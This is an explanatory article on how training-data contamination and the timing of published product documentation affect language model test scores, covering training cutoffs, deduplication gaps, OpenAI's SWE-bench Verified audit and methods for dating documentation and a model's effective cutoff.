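# Training-data contamination and publication timing in domain-specific evaluations of language models

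## Training cutoffs, published documentation and what a test score can mean

A language model test is contaminated when information about its answers reaches the model by some means other than the ability the test is meant to measure. In the simple case, someone leaks an exam's questions and answers online, a developer trains a model on a copy of the web that includes them, and the model then scores well for reasons that have little to do with skill.

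Tests in a particular domain, such as a software library, a laboratory instrument or a branch of medicine, are prone to a form of contamination that is harder to spot. Test writers usually base their questions on documents that were already public. For a product, these are manuals, specifications, release notes and API references (descriptions of the commands that a piece of software accepts), collectively called product documentation. A model that learned from the documentation can answer questions about the product from memory. If the test was meant to measure how well the model reasons about an unfamiliar product, the score no longer does so. Whether this can have happened depends mostly on when the documentation became public and when the developer stopped adding text to the training data.

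### Training and the cutoff

A language model produces text by repeatedly estimating which word or piece of a word should come next. It learns to do this from an enormous quantity of existing text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of general-purpose AI systems and how developers build them, divides development into stages. Developers first collect text from across the internet, clean it, and filter out duplicates and some harmful material. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples, and the training procedure adjusts its weights when it makes mistakes. The weights are the numbers that set how strongly the units inside the model influence one another, and they store whatever the model retains from the text. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers then refine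 the model with smaller sets of chosen examples and with rewards for good answers.

After training ends, a model's weights stay fixed until the developer trains it again. If a company publishes a manual a week later, the model won't have learned from it.

The training cutoff is the date a developer gives as the end of a model's training data. Anthropic's specifications page *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a training data cutoff of June 2026 and a release date of 1 September 2026. OpenAI's equivalent page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026. The gap between cutoff and release can be short, but there is always some gap, and the time since the cutoff keeps growing while people use the model.

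A model's training data doesn't end as sharply as a single cutoff date suggests. Anthropic also publishes a "reliable knowledge cutoff", which it defines as the date through which a model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Fable 5.1, this is the same as the training data cutoff. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, but Anthropic's help page *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the training data. A manual from May 2025 would fall between the two dates. The model may have learned from it, but the training data probably included few copies and little discussion of it, since people keep writing about a product for years after its launch. The effective cutoff for a particular source, meaning the date of the version that best matches the model's knowledge, can also differ from the stated date. The *International AI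 Safety Report* notes that the public knows little about how developers build most of the advanced models, so outsiders mostly have to take the stated date on trust.

### Answering from the weights and answering from the prompt

A model answers by recall when it relies on what its weights hold. Evaluators can instead put the documentation in the prompt, the text that a model receives when someone asks it a question. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 accepts up to one million tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 555,000 words, so most product manuals would fit whole. Evaluators call a test open-book if the prompt includes the documentation and closed-book if it doesn't.

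A third route to contamination is search-time contamination, in which a model uses a search tool to find the test's answers during the test. No training cutoff prevents this. OpenAI lists web search and file search among the tools that GPT-6 Astra can use, so an evaluator who wants to know what is stored in the model's weights has to switch the tools off.

An open-book test, which puts the answer in the prompt, only partly solves the problem. As Augenstein (2026) points out in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, models often ignore text in the prompt when it disagrees with what they learned in training. Researchers study these knowledge conflicts by putting false statements in the prompt, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then asking for the capital of Poland. In earlier experiments of this kind, models gave the memorised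 answer more often when the country and the false city were more common. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), however, reports that the effect of a topic's frequency varies across some models and that post-training shifts the balance inconsistently across model families. Rewording the question or adding irrelevant prose can also change which source a model relies on.

An open-book score can also reflect recall. When the manual matches what the model remembers from training, a correct answer doesn't show which of the two it came from. The model may also give last year's answer with this year's manual in its prompt. The evaluator will see this as a reading failure, but a model with no memory of the product would not have made the error.

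Any test of reasoning also involves some recall. A model working from a manual it has never seen still needs English, arithmetic and some idea of what a valve is, all of which it learned in training. This general knowledge doesn't count as contamination, because a person reading the manual would bring it too. Contamination occurs when the training data supplied the particular facts that the test expects the model to get from the manual or work out.

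### When recall is what the user wants

Most people who ask a model about a popular product want it to use what it learned in training. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) distinguish verbatim memorisation, where a model reproduces a passage word for word, from factual memorisation, where it has learned what the passage meant and can use it elsewhere. They call the second kind "almost always considered a desirable trait". Their example is a user who asks why cats see well in the dark and gets a correct answer, although the explanation appeared in the model's training data only in an encyclopedia-style article about cats' eyes. A programmer who asks about a common function in a widely used software library is in the same position, and it would make no sense to mark the model down for having learned the answer in training.

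Some tests measure recall on purpose. One part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) requires every answer to have explicit support in Wikipedia, so that models will very likely have seen the facts in training. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) contains 1,000 factual prompts for models to answer without tools. These tests require prior exposure to the source, because a model cannot recall facts it has never seen.

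Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench to measure what they call context learning, the ability to pick up new knowledge from the prompt and apply it. In one kind of task, a model reads a complex new product manual and then troubleshoots the product. Prior exposure would ruin such a task, since a model already trained on information about the product could troubleshoot it without learning from the manual.

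Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) state as a general rule in *Benchmark Contamination* that prior access becomes contamination only when it lets a model reach the score by some means other than the claimed capability. They compare two students who both get 92% on an exam, one by reasoning through every question and the other with earlier access to the answer key. An examiner could at least ask a student what they had seen beforehand, but with most models nobody outside the developer can check what the model had seen.

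Contamination therefore depends as much on the claim a test score is used to support as on the test itself. A hospital that already owns a certain scanner may want an assistant for its technicians. A closed-book test on the scanner's public manual suits that purpose, and it is an advantage if the model passes because it memorised the manual. A manufacturer choosing a model to support a scanner that it will launch next spring would learn very little from the same score, because it needs to know how the model handles a manual that the model cannot have memorised.

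### Leaked questions and leaked sources

Angulo and colleagues sort contamination into five types, and published documentation makes the first two the easiest to confuse. Direct contamination means that the training data included the test items themselves, verbatim or reworded. Derivative contamination means that the training data included the documents the items were based on, but not the items themselves.

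Angulo and colleagues separate the two by asking whether keeping the test secret would have prevented the exposure. If the items got into the training data in any form, including translations and paraphrases, secrecy would have helped and the contamination is direct. In a 2023 experiment they cite, training a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test items raised its performance to the level of the much stronger GPT-4. Filters that search for matching strings of words can miss such items.

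Keeping a test private does not prevent contamination if the training data includes the material that the test is based on. Suppose an evaluator writes 200 questions about a public manual, keeps them offline and shows them to nobody. The answers are all in the manual, which has been on the manufacturer's website for two years, where anyone assembling training data could have copied it. Even if the question "What does alarm code 4 mean?" was never in a model's training data, the list of alarm codes may have been. Angulo and colleagues describe a private test in clinical genomics with items drawn from published case reports, and call such a test "contaminated upon creation". They expect the same problem wherever experts must put the truth on public record before anyone can write a test about it, including in law and cybersecurity.

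Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested derivative contamination on a small scale, by checking whether training on source documents helps a model answer questions it has never seen. They used invented facts so that no model could already know the answers. They had a language model write documents about 100 fictional events in five styles, including news articles, encyclopedia entries and blog posts, along with questions about each event. They scored only the questions that this same model could not answer without the document. They then trained several existing models further on a mixture of about 5% fictional documents and 95% ordinary web text, leaving the questions out. Accuracy on multiple-choice versions of the questions still rose, and it rose more in the larger models. Training on the web text alone brought no such improvement.

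Accuracy also rose, by slightly less, on questions about events that the researchers had left out of the training documents. Some of the gain may therefore have come from the models getting used to the style of the fictional material, or from unintended overlap between the events, but the experiment doesn't show how much. Training on bare, structured fact sheets about the events helped least, even though the models memorised most of those sheets. There were far fewer fact sheets than documents, so the comparison is imperfect, but it is consistent with other research in which models learned a fact better after seeing it in varied wording. A model probably learns more about a pump with a manual, three tutorials and a long forum thread than about a pump with only a data sheet.

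Advice to test authors has started to reflect this. The checklist in *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of whether tests of language models measure what they claim to, recommends holding back some test items, which deals with direct contamination. It separately recommends investigating whether the "benchmark source materials" were already in common training data.

### An invented example: one pump, two manuals, two models

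In this invented example, a company published the manual for its laboratory pump online in March 2025. The pump pushes liquid through tubing at a steady rate. In September 2026, the company released a redesigned version and published a new manual for it. The new manual repeats much of the old one, but some things changed, including alarm code 4, which means blocked tubing in the first manual and an overheated motor in the second.

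There are two language models. Model A has a training cutoff of January 2026, and Model B has a training cutoff of January 2025.

Model B's training data end in January 2025, two months before the first manual comes out in March 2025. Model A's training data end in January 2026, when the first manual has been public for ten months. The second manual comes out in September 2026, after both cutoffs. Model A's training data can therefore include the first manual but not the second, and Model B's can include neither.

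The dates establish only that the manual could have been in Model A's training data. The developer may never have collected the manufacturer's website or may have filtered the manual out. Even if the manual was included, it may have been one document among billions and left no usable trace in the model.

An evaluator writes a secret set of questions about the first pump and gives it to both models closed-book, with search switched off. If Model A answers that code 4 means blocked tubing, it may well be recalling the manual. Model B has no manual to recall, so a right answer from it must have another source, such as a lucky guess, a convention that many pumps share, or something the company published before the launch. The difference between the two models' scores may not be due to contamination alone, because Model A is also newer and may be better at this sort of question.

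Neither model's training data can include the manual for the redesigned pump, and the evaluator supplies it in the prompt. Model B has no prior knowledge of the pump, but Model A may have retained information from the first manual, which will be right wherever the design stayed the same and wrong about code 4. If Model A answers "blocked tubing" even with the new manual in its prompt, that is a knowledge conflict, and the information that would have raised its score on the old pump has lowered its score on the new one.

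## How published documentation enters a model and raises its score

A company's online manual gets into a model's weights mostly automatically. People copy the manual and write about it, model developers collect what they find online, and training stores some of it in the weights. One line from the documentation of Django, a free framework for building websites in Python, is a good example because it also matters in a well-known case of contamination.

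Django (2022) published the release notes for version 4.1 in August 2022. One entry in a long list of changes describes a new option, `edit_only`, which "allows preventing new objects creation". A programmer can use it for a web form that lets people change existing records but not add new ones.

### From a web page to the training data

Django's notes appear in several public places. The copy on Read the Docs, a site that hosts software manuals, has the same `edit_only` line. The Debian project, which distributes a free operating system, keeps the notes in its public source archive. The Japanese edition has a Japanese title but leaves the `edit_only` line in English, and a public code mirror holds a draft of the notes marked as under development.

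At this stage, a company can prevent exposure only by not publishing the manual openly, for example by keeping it behind a customer login. Taking down the original does little to limit exposure once other sites have copies.

People other than the developers also write about a product. *CodeRAG-Bench* (2024), a study of whether looking things up helps models write code, gives a rough idea of the proportions. It drew on 34,000 pages of official documentation for Python libraries, 79,400 online tutorials and 1.7 million files from GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. Many of those tutorials and files have nothing to do with any particular manual, but a popular library will have far more written about it by other people than by its own developers.

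Developers of language models then collect this material, often on purpose. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (2024) describes how an open project to build models for programming downloaded documentation for the most popular software libraries, preferring Read the Docs for Python libraries that had pages there. The project also searched existing web crawls for addresses containing "docs." and crawled 23 documentation websites, including those for NVIDIA's products and the engineering software MATLAB. It added GitHub issues (public bug reports and requests), pull requests (proposed code changes and the discussion around them) and notebooks that mix code with explanation.

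Other projects use similar sources. The training data for *EngGPT2* (2026) came partly from a collection that contains 54 GB of GitHub issues and 32 GB of recorded code changes. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) describes a dataset that includes questions, answers and comments from the Stack Exchange forums.

A developer can leave a source out of the training data, as *StarCoder 2* did with pull requests whose owners had opted out. But if a manufacturer opts its website out, forum answers that quote the manual remain in the data. Publication timing is a more reliable way to exclude a manual, since a crawl can't contain one published after it.

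### Why removing duplicates leaves copies behind

Before training, developers remove repeated text. Exact deduplication deletes passages that match word for word, often in runs of 50 tokens or more. Many developers use MinHash to catch copies with small differences. It reduces each document to a short fingerprint of its word sequences and discards documents whose fingerprints are too similar.

Deduplication misses a lot of repeated material. *StarCoder 2* compared pages from its crawled documentation sites only with others from the same site, so this comparison couldn't detect two sites hosting the same notes. FineWeb, a large public collection of web text, removed near-duplicates only within each snapshot (one round of crawling), and *GneissWeb* (2025) reports that repeated passages remained both within and across documents. A manual page that stays online for two years can therefore enter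 such a collection several times even if nobody reposts it. Tutorials and forum answers also get past deduplication, because they put the same facts in different words.

Near-copies matter almost as much as exact ones. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) inserted invented 100-token passages into books, ten copies of each, and further trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on those books. They measured how well the model's predictions separated the inserted passages from similar ones it had never seen, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Ten identical copies gave 0.90. Changing four tokens per copy lowered this only to 0.87, and changing 32 lowered it to 0.68, still above the 0.59 for a single copy. Near-copies are also common in real data. In The Pile, a widely used training dataset, almost 30% of the repeated passages they collected had at least one near-copy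 differing by four tokens or fewer.

Developers can also change the training itself. The open model *Apertus* (2025) used Goldfish Loss, which skips some tokens so that the model never learns a passage whole. Whether a token is skipped depends on the 50 tokens before it, so a small edit to the text changes which tokens are skipped, and a slightly different second copy can teach the model what the first left out. This is a serious weakness for documentation, because successive versions of a manual are mostly the same text with small edits.

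### What repetition does

Models are much more likely to retain text that appears often in their training data. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports how many email addresses researchers recovered from the Enron archive, a public collection of a bankrupt energy company's emails that forms part of The Pile. Of 1,806 addresses that occurred once in the training data, they recovered 3. Of 4,422 that occurred at least 50 times, they recovered 1,191, or about one in four. The recovery rate stayed almost flat up to 13 occurrences, then rose steeply. Larger models also memorise more and need fewer repetitions, according to the earlier research that Kirchenbauer and colleagues review. Removing copies therefore reduces the exposure, even where it can't eliminate it. *Merlin* (2026) cites an earlier result in which deleting exact repeats cut word-for-word memorisation about tenfold.

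Repetition has a less certain effect on a model's ability to answer questions with a text than on its ability to recite it. *How2Everything* (2026) tested a case close to that of a manual. In an extra stage of training, two open models were shown a set of documents containing how-to instructions 0, 1, 3, 6 or 10 times, and were then scored on procedures extracted from those documents. After ten showings, the models had nearly memorised the documents. The smaller model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between at each step, fell from 10.4 to 1.4. But scores on the procedures rose only modestly, and didn't always rise with more showings.

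*MemoReason* (2026) also tested whether replacing names with invented ones lowered an open model's accuracy more on documents whose original names were common in its training data. Across 100 documents, it found no clear relationship (a correlation of −0.10, with a confidence interval that includes zero). The average frequency of the names is a crude measure of exposure, so the analysis may have missed an effect.

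In Kirchenbauer's experiment with fictional events, by contrast, accuracy rose after training on the source documents. The type of question probably explains the difference. A model can often work out sensible steps for repairing a bicycle tyre without having read that particular guide, but it can't work out that alarm code 4 on a pump means blocked tubing, or that Django's developers called their option `edit_only`. Documentation is full of arbitrary details like these, and prior exposure should help most with questions that depend on them.

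### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 from an older test, SWE-bench. Each task comes from a resolved GitHub issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects, including Django. The model receives the issue's text and the code from before the developers' fix, and must write its own fix. It passes the task if its fix passes automatic tests that the model can't see.

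OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on the test in February 2026. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know what caused the remaining failures. It concluded that many of the tasks were faulty and that models had been trained on some of the answers.

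To look for contamination, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 had the task's ID, description, official fix and hidden tests, and 15 turns to try different ways of drawing out details. A judge model graded how much task-specific information the answers contained. In the worst cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't disclosed too much itself, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

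All three models reproduced material they shouldn't have known:

- GPT-5.2 received part of the description of a Django login bug. It named the right file and function and wrote the two lines of code that the official fix adds.
- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment word for word, along with four lines of code that a fix to the astronomy library Astropy had removed.
- Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID of another Django task. It reproduced details of the task description and the corrected pattern for checking usernames, including the line numbers.

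OpenAI slightly overstates the match when it describes GPT-5.2's answer as the exact official fix. In the published transcript, the two lines come too early in the function, before a step that looks for the username under another name, so the recalled version could reject some valid logins. Still, the model was clearly trained on the fix or something close to it. OpenAI published examples but no count of contaminated tasks. The audit is good evidence that all three models were trained on some of the material, but it doesn't show how many points they gained from it.

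Separately, experienced engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the hidden tests required details that a correct fix didn't need, such as a new function with a particular name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the task description left out. Since OpenAI picked tasks that o3 had trouble with, the 59.4% doesn't apply to all 500 tasks.

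Flawed tests and contamination make each other worse. If the hidden tests require a particular name that isn't in the task, a good programmer who has never seen the official fix will probably fail, but a model that has memorized the name can pass. OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks it had considered almost impossible.

### The case of `edit_only`

In OpenAI's example, the hidden tests for a task require Django's `edit_only` option, although the task description doesn't explicitly ask for it. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning: "There is also `edit_only` parameter maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2."

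OpenAI takes this to mean that the model had information about Django's release notes, which would have supplied both the name and the version. But the published reasoning doesn't mention the notes, and the name was public long before they came out. Graham (2016) requested the feature in the ticket *Provide a way for model formsets to disallow new object creation* and described it as an "edit only" view. *GSoC Task 6* (2019), a blog post by a developer working on the request, uses the name `edit_only`. The name also appears in Graham's ticket from July 2019 onwards, and in September 2021 another contributor reported there that he had written an entry for the release notes. GPT-5.2 could have learned the name from any of these pages, from Django's code, or from a tutorial.

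GPT-5.2 could also have guessed the name `edit_only` from the words "edit only" in the request. However, Rav (2016), in a thread of the same title, proposed calling the option `can_create`, so there was at least one other natural name. GPT-5.2 also described the option as already existing in Django, although the code it was given had no such option. The version number is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the model could see that it was working on a development version of 4.1. Memory is still the most likely explanation, but the transcript doesn't show which page the memory came from.

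Derivative contamination alone could have given GPT-5.2 the name, so keeping SWE-bench offline or filtering its tasks out of the training data wouldn't have solved the problem. Choosing a change that Django made after the model's training cutoff would have solved it, as would stating the required name in the task, so that having seen it in training gave no advantage. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where the same probing found fewer and milder cases.

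### Leaking a test on purpose

Nobody outside OpenAI can compare GPT-5.2 with an otherwise identical model whose training data excluded Django, so the audit can't measure the size of the effect. Researchers can train both versions of a smaller model and compare them.

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) measured how leaking test data into training affects scores on three datasets for detecting security flaws in code. They trained a small model, CodeT5+, on part of each dataset and tested it on another part. Then they trained five more models per dataset, adding 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of the test items to the training data. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that drops when the model misses flaws or raises false alarms. With 20% of the test items leaked, F1 rose by 0.08 to 0.11, and it kept rising almost linearly as they leaked more.

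This is a concentrated case of direct contamination. The models trained on the leaked items for ten full passes shortly before the test, so the size of the gain doesn't apply to a page that appeared once among billions of others in a large model's training data.

Evertz and colleagues also looked for leakage in seven existing models, four of them commercial. They took 100 functions and 100 commit messages (programmers' short descriptions of a change) from one of the datasets, gave each model the first half of each item, and asked for the rest. No model completed any of them, even approximately. They also fine-tuned one commercial model on 1,000 full commit messages, in case its safety training was suppressing memorized text, but it still didn't reproduce any of the original messages.

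They call this strong evidence that leakage is unlikely here, which seems too confident. They ran the models with randomness switched off, and *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) cites research in which repeated sampling recovered training text that this kind of query missed. They also looked for the projects' web pages and found none, but they searched only the crawls listed in the 2020 GPT-3 paper, which is years older than the models they tested. A model can also learn facts from a text without being able to recite it.

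### Test questions in other words

The writing that builds up around a product rarely contains a test question word for word, but it may contain an equivalent question. A forum post asking why a pump shows code 4 is close to the test question "What does alarm code 4 mean?", and the replies include the answer.

Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for semantic duplicates of test items in the training data of Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish its data. They count a training text as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, however different the wording. They searched all of the post-training data and a 1% sample of the pre-training data. A program found the texts closest in meaning to each test item, and a language model judged whether they were equivalent.

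Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The best single standard filter for removing test items caught 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. All the standard filters together caught 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates.

The MBPP figure is less alarming than it sounds. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, a standard exercise, so any large collection of Python code will contain solutions to it.

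Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples were equivalent to any given MBPP item. To measure the effect of duplicates at that rate, they used MuSR, a set of reasoning problems for which they had found no duplicates in the data they searched. They wrote four reworded versions of each item in one half of the test, mixed them into 10,000 training examples, and trained three models on the mixture. Accuracy on the other half of the test, for which they had added no duplicates, was 10 to 11 percentage points higher than when the same models were trained on clean examples.

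The gain is surprising, since the models had practised on different questions, but there are reasons for caution. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 arose because its score on the clean version fell from 57.4% to 51.0% during training. The reworded items also made up 5% of the training mixture, because the researchers duplicated 125 items at once. To check whether the models had simply become better at reasoning, the researchers used a related test as a control. Olmo 3 didn't improve on it, but was scoring close to chance. In a separate experiment with MBPP, training on duplicates raised the score on a related programming test from 55.3% to 67.0%, so at least some of what the model learned was useful elsewhere.

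If the result also holds for documentation, an evaluator can't avoid contamination by writing new questions about an old manual. The model may have been trained on hundreds of forum questions of the same type, which could raise its score on the new questions even if no forum question matches them.

### Base models that recite whole tests

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) shows how completely a model can recall test items when the items themselves are in its training data. The researchers used four base models, which have been pre-trained but not post-trained and will continue almost any text. For each of 20 public tests, they gave the models a few solved examples and one question, then let them keep writing after answering.

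Some models went on to write out other questions from the same test that were not in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced programming problems in their original order with the official solutions, including a typo ("examble") in one of them. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the question, any answer options and the official answer all matched. They also recalculated each model's average score with every leaked item marked wrong.

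| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming), leaked | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (basic science), leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics), leaked | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA-Main (graduate science), leaked | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| Average score, 20 tests | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
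| Average with leaked items marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last. Its adjusted score of 68.55 is harsh, because a model might have solved some of the leaked problems without remembering them, so it isn't an estimate of what ERNIE would have scored with clean training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* warns that a leak rate of zero doesn't prove that the data were clean. Matches can also occur without a leak. All four models appeared to leak 13% to 14% of a test called WinoGrande, but its sentences come in pairs that differ by one word, so a model that sees one can write the other without having seen it before.

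This method would also miss derivative contamination, because a model trained on a manual, but not on the test based on it, would have no test questions to reproduce.

### Languages with much and little public material

If public material raises scores, models should do better on products that people have written a lot about. *IndustryCode* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough way to check this. It tests models on 125 industrial programming projects, divided into 579 smaller tasks, in four languages. Python and C++ have far more public code than the other two, MATLAB and the statistics language Stata, which are more specialised.

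The scores don't follow that order. On the smaller tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 61.8% in Python and 72.8% in MATLAB, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 59.7% and 77.9%. GPT-5.2 scored about the same in both, at 48.5% and 47.1%. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp shows the expected pattern, with 49.5% in Python and 27.9% in MATLAB, but it did even worse in C++, at 13.6%. The Stata scores mean very little because the test has only three Stata projects.

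This is weak evidence against an effect of documentation, because the comparison is correlational and the tasks differ in more than language. Most of the MATLAB projects are about operations research or genetic computation, while the Python ones range from chemical engineering to finance, and nobody has established that they are equally hard. Zeng and colleagues also didn't measure how much public material each language has. MATLAB may have less public code than Python, but its thorough official manual was one of the sites the *StarCoder 2* team crawled. Most of the source code was private, and Zeng and colleagues rewrote it to make recall harder, which would weaken any advantage from exposure.

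Zeng and colleagues' analysis of the errors fits the exposure explanation better. Only 8.4% of the failures were reasoning errors, while 32.8% were syntax errors and 19.6% were hallucinations, such as calls to functions that don't exist. They suspect that the models lacked specialised training text. That is plausible, since manuals supply syntax and function names, but the same errors could have other causes. To test the explanation, an evaluator would have to keep the task fixed and change only what the model could have read about it, for instance by renaming a library the model already knows, as SE-Bench does.

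## Finding out what was public and what a model had read

To work out whether a model could have learned a product's documentation in training, an evaluator needs to know when the information became public and when the model's training data ended. Companies announce their products and many developers state a training cutoff, but an evaluator who relies on either date can mistake a contaminated test for a clean one. Details of a product often become public before the product is released, and a model can learn things from after its stated cutoff.

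### Dating the documentation

A feature's name can be public years before its release. The release notes for Django's `edit_only` option came out in August 2022, but the name had been on Django's public bug tracker since July 2019. An evaluator relying on the release notes would have concluded that no model with a training cutoff between those dates had the name in its training data.

Many software projects work in public like this, and companies also publish betas and draft documentation to get feedback. For hardware, patent offices generally publish applications 18 months after the first filing, which can be long before the product goes on sale. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission regulates devices that give off radio signals and puts many of their user manuals online, though a manufacturer can ask it to withhold a manual temporarily. The most common source of early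 exposure is probably the previous version of the product, because a new manual usually repeats most of the old one.

A document can therefore be much newer than the facts in it. Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem when they built *LLMLagBench*, a test of how recent a model's knowledge is. They had a language model write questions from news articles with known publication dates. It used an April 2022 article to write a question about who won the 2021 Grand National, a British horse race held a year before the article was published. The researchers checked about 8,400 questions by hand and kept 1,713.

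An evaluator can date the facts behind a product test as follows:

1. Write down the exact fact that each question depends on, such as the meaning of one alarm code. Facts from the same manual can have different dates.
2. Look for the fact in earlier versions of the product. If it hasn't changed, it is as old as the first version that had it.
3. Search for distinctive names and phrases wherever early material appears: code repositories, bug trackers, beta programmes, draft standards, patents, regulatory filings, distributors' catalogues and forums.
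4. Check each date against a record that the publisher can't easily alter, such as a web archive's copy of the page. The date printed on a page may be that of its last edit, and a code repository may have been private for years before its owner opened it.
5. Ask the manufacturer who received the documentation before release, and whether any of it was on an open website.
6. Record the earliest date found for each fact, along with the evidence.

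An archived copy from May proves that a page was public by then, but the page may have been public earlier. A search can therefore show that a model might have seen a fact, but can never completely rule this out. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) sorts 9,000 financial questions by the month in which their answers became public, but acknowledges that some of the information may have circulated earlier through professional channels.

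### How a stated cutoff can mislead

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that developers publish cutoff dates for purposes other than helping evaluators separate test material from training data. It warns that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date. The system prompt, a set of instructions that a developer adds to every conversation, can also contain newer facts.

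A stated date can be unclear even when the developer defines its terms. The May 2026 version of Anthropic's *Models overview* gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 a reliable knowledge cutoff of August 2025 and a training data cutoff of January 2026. But Anthropic states on a help page that the same model "was trained on data up until August 2025". If the help page is right, a manual from November 2025 would be safe to use in a test, but if the overview is right, the model may have been trained on it.

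Stated cutoff dates also change after a model's release. In 2025, Anthropic said the knowledge of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was most extensive and reliable through March 2025. In the later table, Anthropic changed that date to January 2025 and gave March 2025 as the end of the training data. OpenAI lists one "knowledge cutoff" for GPT-6 Astra and doesn't define the term.

Asking the model for its training cutoff is less reliable. When Pęzik and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, its output was September 2021, nearly three years before the July 2024 cutoff given by OpenAI.

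The safest date is the model's release date, since a model can't have been trained on text from after its release. This holds only if the weights stay the same, so an evaluator should test a fixed version of the model and record which one. The release date may be later than necessary. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September 2026 with a stated cutoff of 30 April, so an evaluator who uses the release date gives up four months of documentation that the model probably never saw.

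### The Dated Data method

Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Dated Data*, asked which version of a changing text a model knows best. They took 5,000 of the most heavily edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They then measured how well various models predicted each version, using perplexity. For a passage of $N$ tokens, the standard formula is

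$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and models usually predict text better if they trained on it.

Cheng and colleagues used the first 512 tokens of each article. For each month $m$, they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the results and averaged the rest to get $P_m$. They then rescaled the averages to run from 0 to 1:

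$$R_m = \frac{P_m - P_{\min}}{P_{\max} - P_{\min}}$$

The effective cutoff is the month in which this relative perplexity is lowest. The low point isn't always sharp, so they advise treating the cutoff as a range of dates.

For three families of models trained on The Pile, the method gave an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy in that dataset. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its effective cutoff was in mid-2019. Over 80% of the Wikipedia text in that data came from versions older than 2023.

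Cheng and colleagues found two causes:

- Deduplication missed many copies. One dataset held two versions of the article on the Qing dynasty that differed only in their reference numbers, and RedPajama's data held the article on the actor Adam Sandler ten times.
- New crawls contain old text. Developers often add recent snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, to bring a model up to date, but a 2023 snapshot includes copies of Wikipedia articles going back to 2016.

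Another model, FalconRW, had an effective cutoff for Wikipedia of around January 2020. Its developers had excluded Wikipedia's own site, so the text came from copies on other sites. With a manufacturer's manual, copies of old editions could easily outnumber copies of the current one.

RedPajama's training data included the 2023 copy, so its result doesn't mean that the model had seen nothing from after 2019. An effective cutoff helps predict which edition of a manual a model will recall, but an evaluator shouldn't use it to rule out contamination of a test.

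The method gave consistent results with as few as 100 articles, so it could work on a large documentation site with archived versions. But the method needs the probabilities that a model assigns to a given text, and many commercial models don't provide them.

### Dating a model by what it can answer

Later researchers avoided this problem by asking models about dated events and looking for the point where the answers get worse. Pęzik and colleagues found a drop at September 2023 for gpt-oss-120b, ten months before its stated cutoff, and two drops for Claude Sonnet 4, at February 2023 and December 2024. They suggest that such partial cutoffs may come from different stages of training.

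The earlier drop may reflect harder questions rather than a change in training data. At least eleven models from nine developers show a drop in the same two weeks of February 2023, and it seems unlikely that so many companies changed their training data at the same point. Refusals are another difficulty, because a model may decline to answer a question about a recent event even if it was trained on the answer.

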